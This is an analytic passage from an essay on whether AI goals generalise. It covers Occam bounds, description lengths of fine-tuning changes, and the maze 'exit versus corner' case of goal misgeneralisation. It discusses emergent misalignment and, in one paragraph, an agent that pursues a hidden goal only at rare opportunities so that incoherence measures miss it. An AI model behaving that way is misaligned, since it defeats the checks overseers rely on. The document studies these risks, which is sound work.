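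Hägele and colleagues conclude that when advanced systems fail at complex tasks, the failures are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. One of their experiments suggests why. They trained networks of various sizes to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. As network size increased, bias fell much faster than variance. Hägele and colleagues interpret this to mean that networks learn the right objective sooner than they learn to pursue it through a long sequence of steps. In terms of the extrapolation argument, (b) improves faster than (c).

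They also argue that systems that optimise a fixed objective are vanishingly rare among all possible systems that change over time, so we shouldn't expect AI to become an optimiser without considerable effort. This is another counting argument, and training doesn't pick systems at random. The Sokoban agent became an optimiser of sorts even though nobody designed it to be one.

The results also depend on the kind of task. Nearly all the tests had known right answers, and Hägele and colleagues judged that they involved no serious mistakes in what training rewarded. They expect consistent errors to dominate if developers reward the wrong thing, because more capable models will pursue the reward more reliably. The commercial models they tested date from 2025, and later ones can carry out much longer tasks.

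Emergent misalignment may not be a counterexample by this measure, although it seems to be a consistent harmful tendency. If a model gives a harmful answer with probability p and a good one otherwise, then with squared errors the bias term is p², the variance is p(1 − p), and the incoherence is 1 − p. Li and colleagues' medical-advice model gave harmful answers 4.48 per cent of the time. If that rate were the same for every question, the incoherence would be about 96 per cent.

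The measure also has a weakness, because it would give the same 96 per cent whether the rare harmful answers had nothing in common or all served a single aim. An agent that pursues a hidden goal only when it sees a good opportunity would look incoherent if opportunities seemed to come up at random. Hägele and colleagues found that averaging several answers to each question reduces the variance, but such an agent might need only one opportunity, and many actions can't be undone. A high score is good evidence that a model doesn't fail in the same way every time, but finding out whether its failures have a common purpose requires comparing their consequences.

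## Which kind of simplicity does the extrapolation argument need?

In experiments, only some agents keep pursuing their goals in new situations. A defender of the extrapolation argument might turn to the Occam bound as the natural candidate for a theorem linking simplicity to success in new cases. Roughly, if a rule with a short description fits enough examples, it will probably make few errors on further examples.

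### The Occam bound

An early result of this kind appeared in *Occam's razor* (1987). It showed that anyone with a fast method for finding a nearly shortest rule that fits the observations also has a fast method for learning. The version below follows Karlin (2017), in *Algorithms and Uncertainty*. Suppose someone fixes a language for writing rules and then draws m independent examples from some source. With probability at least 1 − δ, every rule of L bits that fits all m examples has an error rate on further examples from the same source of at most

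(L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / m.

The proof takes three steps.

1. Call a rule bad if its error rate on the source is above ε. A bad rule fits one random example with probability below 1 − ε, so it fits all m with probability below (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm).
2. There are at most 2^L rules of L bits. The probability that at least one bad rule fits everything is no more than the sum of their separate probabilities (the union bound), so it is at most 2^L × e^(−εm).
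3. Setting this equal to δ and solving for ε gives the formula.

For the maze agent, each maze is an example, and a policy fits a maze if it gets the agent to the exit. Let the permitted error rate and δ both be 0.05. The searching policy takes 4,012 bits, of which the goal accounts for 12. If the agent has to learn the whole policy from the mazes, it needs

(4,012 × 0.693 + 3.00) / 0.05 ≈ 55,700 mazes.

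If the developers fixed the world model and planner beforehand, so that training only selects the goal, it needs

(12 × 0.693 + 3.00) / 0.05 ≈ 226.3,

or 227 mazes.

With a thousand training mazes, the bound on the error rate is 1.1 per cent for the 12-bit choice and 278 per cent for the whole policy. A bound above 100 per cent guarantees nothing, and researchers call it vacuous. The memorising policy's bound is vacuous however many mazes it trains on, because the policy stores 400 bits for every maze, so its description length L grows in proportion to the number of mazes m.

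The proof uses the length of a rule only in step 2, to count the alternatives. If someone listed 4,096 policies in advance, 227 mazes would be enough to choose among them even if each policy took a million bits to write out. The 12-bit calculation is an example, since it counts 4,096 complete policies, one for each cell that could be the goal. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, 2026) makes the same point about rules in general, noting that a small set of very complex rules still can't fit many different patterns. Short rules get better guarantees because there are few of them. *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs* (2010) likewise rejects the common idea that such results prove Occam's razor, the advice to prefer simpler explanations.

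Counting adjustable numbers instead of bits can be badly misleading. Sterkenburg gives the example of a rule that labels a point x according to the value of sin(αx). The rule has only one adjustable number, α, yet with the right α it can produce every possible labelling of arbitrarily large sets of points. This works because α can have as many digits as necessary, and each digit takes bits to specify.

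One also has to choose the list of rules before seeing the data. Otherwise one could construct a rule that fits the data perfectly and make it the only rule on the list. An observer who watches an agent in training and then finds a short phrase for its behaviour does something similar. A phrase like "reach the exit" also doesn't identify a policy unless the observer has specified a planner.

Favouring some rules over others can improve the guarantee, but one must also choose the preference in advance, and the mathematics doesn't determine which rules to favour. Each rule gets a weight, the weights add up to at most 1, and ln(1/weight) replaces L ln 2 in the formula. Suppose one cell gets half the weight and the other 4,095 share the rest equally. Then 74 mazes are enough, instead of 227, if the agent's goal is the favoured cell, but the number rises to 241 if the goal is any other cell.

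### Does fine-tuning only choose a goal?

Developers usually pretrain a language model on an enormous amount of text, which provides most of its knowledge, and then fine-tune it for particular tasks. If pretraining supplies the world model and the planner, fine-tuning may resemble the 227-maze case more than the 55,700-maze case.

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, estimated how much information a pretrained model needs to perform a task well. They looked for the shortest program that reaches a given score using the model, without counting the model's weights towards the program's length. This is a form of conditional description length. The programs contained compressed prompts, compressed examples for further training, or small sets of extra weights. On GSM8K, a collection of grade-school maths problems,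 the pretrained models scored between 2.6 and 29.6 per cent without help. A program of 4,358 bits, about half a kilobyte, brought the 32-billion-parameter model Olmo3-32B to 72.2 per cent. A shorter program might reach the same score.

In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) made an even smaller change, adjusting only 13 numbers (208 bits in total) in a version of the language model Qwen2.5 with about 7 billion parameters. Reinforcement learning raised the model's GSM8K score from 76 to 91 per cent. Training the same number of parameters to imitate worked solutions raised it only to 83 per cent. Larger models needed fewer adjusted numbers to nearly match full fine-tuning.

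These experiments measured performance directly, but one can also put the lengths into a bound. The tuned models still make mistakes, so this requires a version for imperfect rules. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error rates on the training examples and on the source differ by at most

√( ((L + 1) ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2m ).

GSM8K has 7,473 training problems. With δ at 0.05, the permitted gap is about 10 percentage points for a 208-bit change and 45 points for a 4,358-bit program. If training had to determine all 7 billion parameters at 16 bits each, the formula for perfect rules would require more than 1.5 trillion independent examples for an error rate of 5 per cent.

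*Tuning without Peeking* (Labiad, Videau and colleagues, 2025) presents a fine-tuning method designed to make such a bound small. The method tries changes to a fixed model, compares the results on the whole training set, and records only which version did better. If each comparison has two possible outcomes, b comparisons can lead to at most 2^b final models, so L is b regardless of how many parameters the changes affect.

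With 150 comparisons on GSM8K, the bound permits a gap of about 8.5 points. In one experiment with this budget, the average gains for three models were 0.3, 0.5 and 2.9 points. These gains are smaller than the gap, so the bound doesn't guarantee that the tuned models are better than the originals. One run that divided 300 comparisons among three searches gained 7 points. Dividing the comparisons this way lowers the permitted gap from about 12 points to 7, because three searches of 100 can lead to at most 3 × 2^100 final models, while a single search of 300 can lead to 2^300.

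Other researchers have derived bounds for whole language models. Many use PAC-Bayes bounds, which become weaker the further training departs from a probability distribution over parameters chosen before seeing the data. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023) gives bounds of this general kind for language models. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024) reports non-vacuous bounds for models of up to 70 billion parameters. According to the 2024 paper, earlier bounds that counted each document as one example required such large changes to pretraining that the models wrote poor text.

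Compression is still usually part of the procedure. According to *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025), one bound for very large models uses both fine-tuning and quantisation, which stores parameters at lower precision. A guarantee for a compressed model doesn't automatically apply to the original.

Fine-tuning differs from the 227-maze case in several ways. The bound requires a starting model produced without the fine-tuning examples, but pretraining text may contain the same problems or very similar ones, a possibility Morris and colleagues mention for Qwen. Besides a world model and a planner, a starting model also has habits and perhaps something like goals from pretraining.

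A short change also doesn't have to be a change of goal. Morris and colleagues suggest that their 13 numbers may mainly alter the model's style, for example by making its answers longer. By contrast, SmolLM3, the smallest model that Vergara-Browne and colleagues tested, needed programs of about 6 gigabytes to reach its best GSM8K score. That looks more like learning new skills than choosing among existing goals. A short change can also have wide effects, as when training on a narrow set of harmful answers makes a model harmful on other subjects.

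### The corner and the exit

The bound applies to further mazes from the same source, but developers can get the same guarantee much more easily by keeping some mazes out of training and testing the trained agent on them. This tests only one policy, so L is 0, and success in 60 mazes is enough. The method works equally well for a policy of 4,012 bits and one of 4 billion. The bound is most useful when all the available data have to go into training.

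The extrapolation argument concerns situations that differ from training. Suppose the maps now mark the exit, which is in the top-right corner of every training maze. One agent's goal is to reach the exit, and another's is to reach the top-right corner. Both have the same map reader and planner, so they make the same moves in every training maze.

More training of this kind can't distinguish between the two goals. By Bayes' rule, each new maze multiplies the odds between them by the ratio of the probabilities they give the observed behaviour. That ratio is always 1, so the odds never change. The Occam bound holds for both agents, and both succeed on further mazes with the exit in the corner. They behave differently only when the exit moves.

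Hubinger and colleagues give an example involving red doors that has the same structure, and they also draw an analogy with evolution. Evolution selected humans for passing on their genes over a vast number of generations, but humans pursue other objectives, and some decide not to have children.

Varied training can separate the goals. If the exit is outside the corner in a fraction q of the training mazes, the probability that m mazes include no such maze is (1 − q)^m. When q is 2 per cent, 149 mazes give a 95 per cent chance of at least one. When q is 0.1 per cent, the same chance requires 2,995 mazes. In an idealised training process that discards any policy that ever fails, one such maze eliminates the corner goal. Real training is less strict, and some CoinRun agents still missed the coin after training in which 2 per cent of levels had it in a random place.

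A low average error rate may hide the problem. With q at 2 per cent, the corner agent fails in only 2 per cent of mazes, so it meets a standard that allows 5 per cent failures. The mazes also have to vary in the right way. Moving the exit doesn't separate "reach the exit" from "reach the red symbol" if the exit's symbol is always red.

The bound can be partly extended to new sources of mazes. If no maze is more than c times as likely in the new source as in the old one, the error rate can rise by at most a factor of c. Suppose that 1 per cent of training mazes contain loops, and the agent then moves to a place where all mazes do, with everything else unchanged. Then c is 100, so keeping errors below 5 per cent there requires a bound of 0.05 per cent in training. For the 12-bit goal, that takes about 22,600 mazes instead of 227. If the exit was always in the corner during training but is sometimes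 elsewhere in the new source, no value of c is large enough, and the guarantee no longer holds.

If training isn't varied, an observer has to know which goal it tends to produce. Inferring this from the lengths of the two goals requires knowing how strongly training is biased towards shorter goals, which is hard to establish for a real network. Length may also be the wrong guide, since networks sort by colour rather than shape when the two rules are equally short. Measuring the tendency directly, by training many similar networks on mazes that fit both goals and then moving the exit, may be more reliable.

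### Which measure goes with which claim

The extrapolation argument uses simplicity mostly to predict which of the successful policies training will produce, whereas the Occam bound uses it to count alternatives. The argument's three claims have different requirements for that prediction.

| Claim | Relevant measure | Other evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| (a) The policy pursues a goal | Simplicity of the whole policy, in the sense that training favours | A comparison with heuristics and mixed policies, or signs of planning inside the system |
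| (b) It pursues the goal we have in mind | Description length of the goal, given the world model and planner | Situations that separate the candidate goals, or a known preference between them |
| (c) Its knowledge and planning still work | No measure of the goal | An accurate world model and enough computation in the new situation |

Claim (a) depends on the simplicity of the whole policy, because training rewards and adjusts whole policies. In the maze example, under the measure that seems closest to an ordinary network, searching takes about 410,000 bits and storing a thousand routes takes 400,000. Storing the routes is slightly simpler for such a network, even though the searching policy has a far shorter program. The goal takes 12 bits under either measure, so this difference can't be inferred from the goal's length.

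Even if training favours search, (a) also requires that a searching system have a coherent objective. Hubinger and colleagues assume this, but say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for a coherent objective.

For (b), the rest of the policy is the same for the exit agent and the corner agent, so only the extra bits needed to select the goal can favour one over the other, and the goal that needs fewer bits may be the wrong one.

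If (a) is true, mistakes about (b) become more serious. Hubinger and colleagues expect a system that searches to keep pursuing its internal objective in new situations, because it computes its actions from that objective. This is the most convincing part of the extrapolation argument, and it applies to whatever goal the system has. An agent that wants the corner should therefore keep seeking it as reliably as the other agent seeks the exit.

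For (c), giving a maze a thousand times as many cells increases the number of bits needed to specify a cell from 12 to 22, but increases the search from about 4,096 steps to 4 million. An agent with a fixed time limit may therefore fail even though the description of its goal is only slightly longer.

The language-model experiments also show that a short description may contain little of an agent's competence. The best program that Vergara-Browne and colleagues found scored 67.6 per cent on GSM8K with the pretrained Olmo3-7B, but the best score with the same network before training was 1.1 per cent. The length of the whole policy doesn't measure competence either, since a detailed world model can still be wrong about what a dotted line means.

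### Objections to this matching

The entry for (a) would be circular if we called a policy simple just because training favours it. The experiments on small networks avoid this by using measures of complexity that don't depend on the results of training.

But nobody has yet found a measure that reliably predicts when a large network will search instead of using heuristics, so (a) currently needs direct evidence, such as signs of planning inside the network.

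Another objection is that the three claims are unnecessary. On this view, the simplest whole policy that fits the training data is the best guess about what the agent will do in any situation, including new ones.

This would make simplicity a guide to the truth, and the theorems don't support that. Sterkenburg defends a preference for simplicity as a means of obtaining guarantees and explicitly avoids assuming that the truth is simple. The guarantees also assume that new examples come from the same source. Outside that source, the objection holds only if training selects the simplest policy under some known measure. Even then, the exit agent and the corner agent may differ by so few bits that a change of programming language reverses which one is simpler.

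The most serious objection is that real networks may not have a separate goal, world model and planner. Carlsmith distinguishes "clean" from "messy" goal-directedness and doubts that one can add up the lengths of the parts in the messy case. If the parts are mixed together, "the length of the goal, given the world model and planner" may not refer to anything.

One can replace it with the length of the shortest program that produces a policy from a given starting model, a measure that doesn't require the policy to have parts. Vergara-Browne and colleagues treat the pretrained model's weights as a single string of bits and make no assumptions about its structure. One could likewise ask how many bits it takes to turn a pretrained model into one that heads for exits, and how many for one that heads for the top-right corner. Moving the exit is still a good test, since it shows where the agent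 goes whether or not the agent stores a goal.

The replacement is weaker in two respects. A short change to a model may adjust many heuristics at once, so such a change is no longer evidence of a short goal. And if moving the exit makes the agent fail, there may be no definite answer to whether its goal or its planning was at fault, which makes the distinction between (b) and (c) less clear.

It is also hard to use for ranking policies. Suppose the shortest known change that produces an exit-seeking model takes 300 bits, and the shortest known for a corner-seeking model takes 350. Both figures are only upper limits, so someone might later find a 200-bit change for the corner-seeking model.
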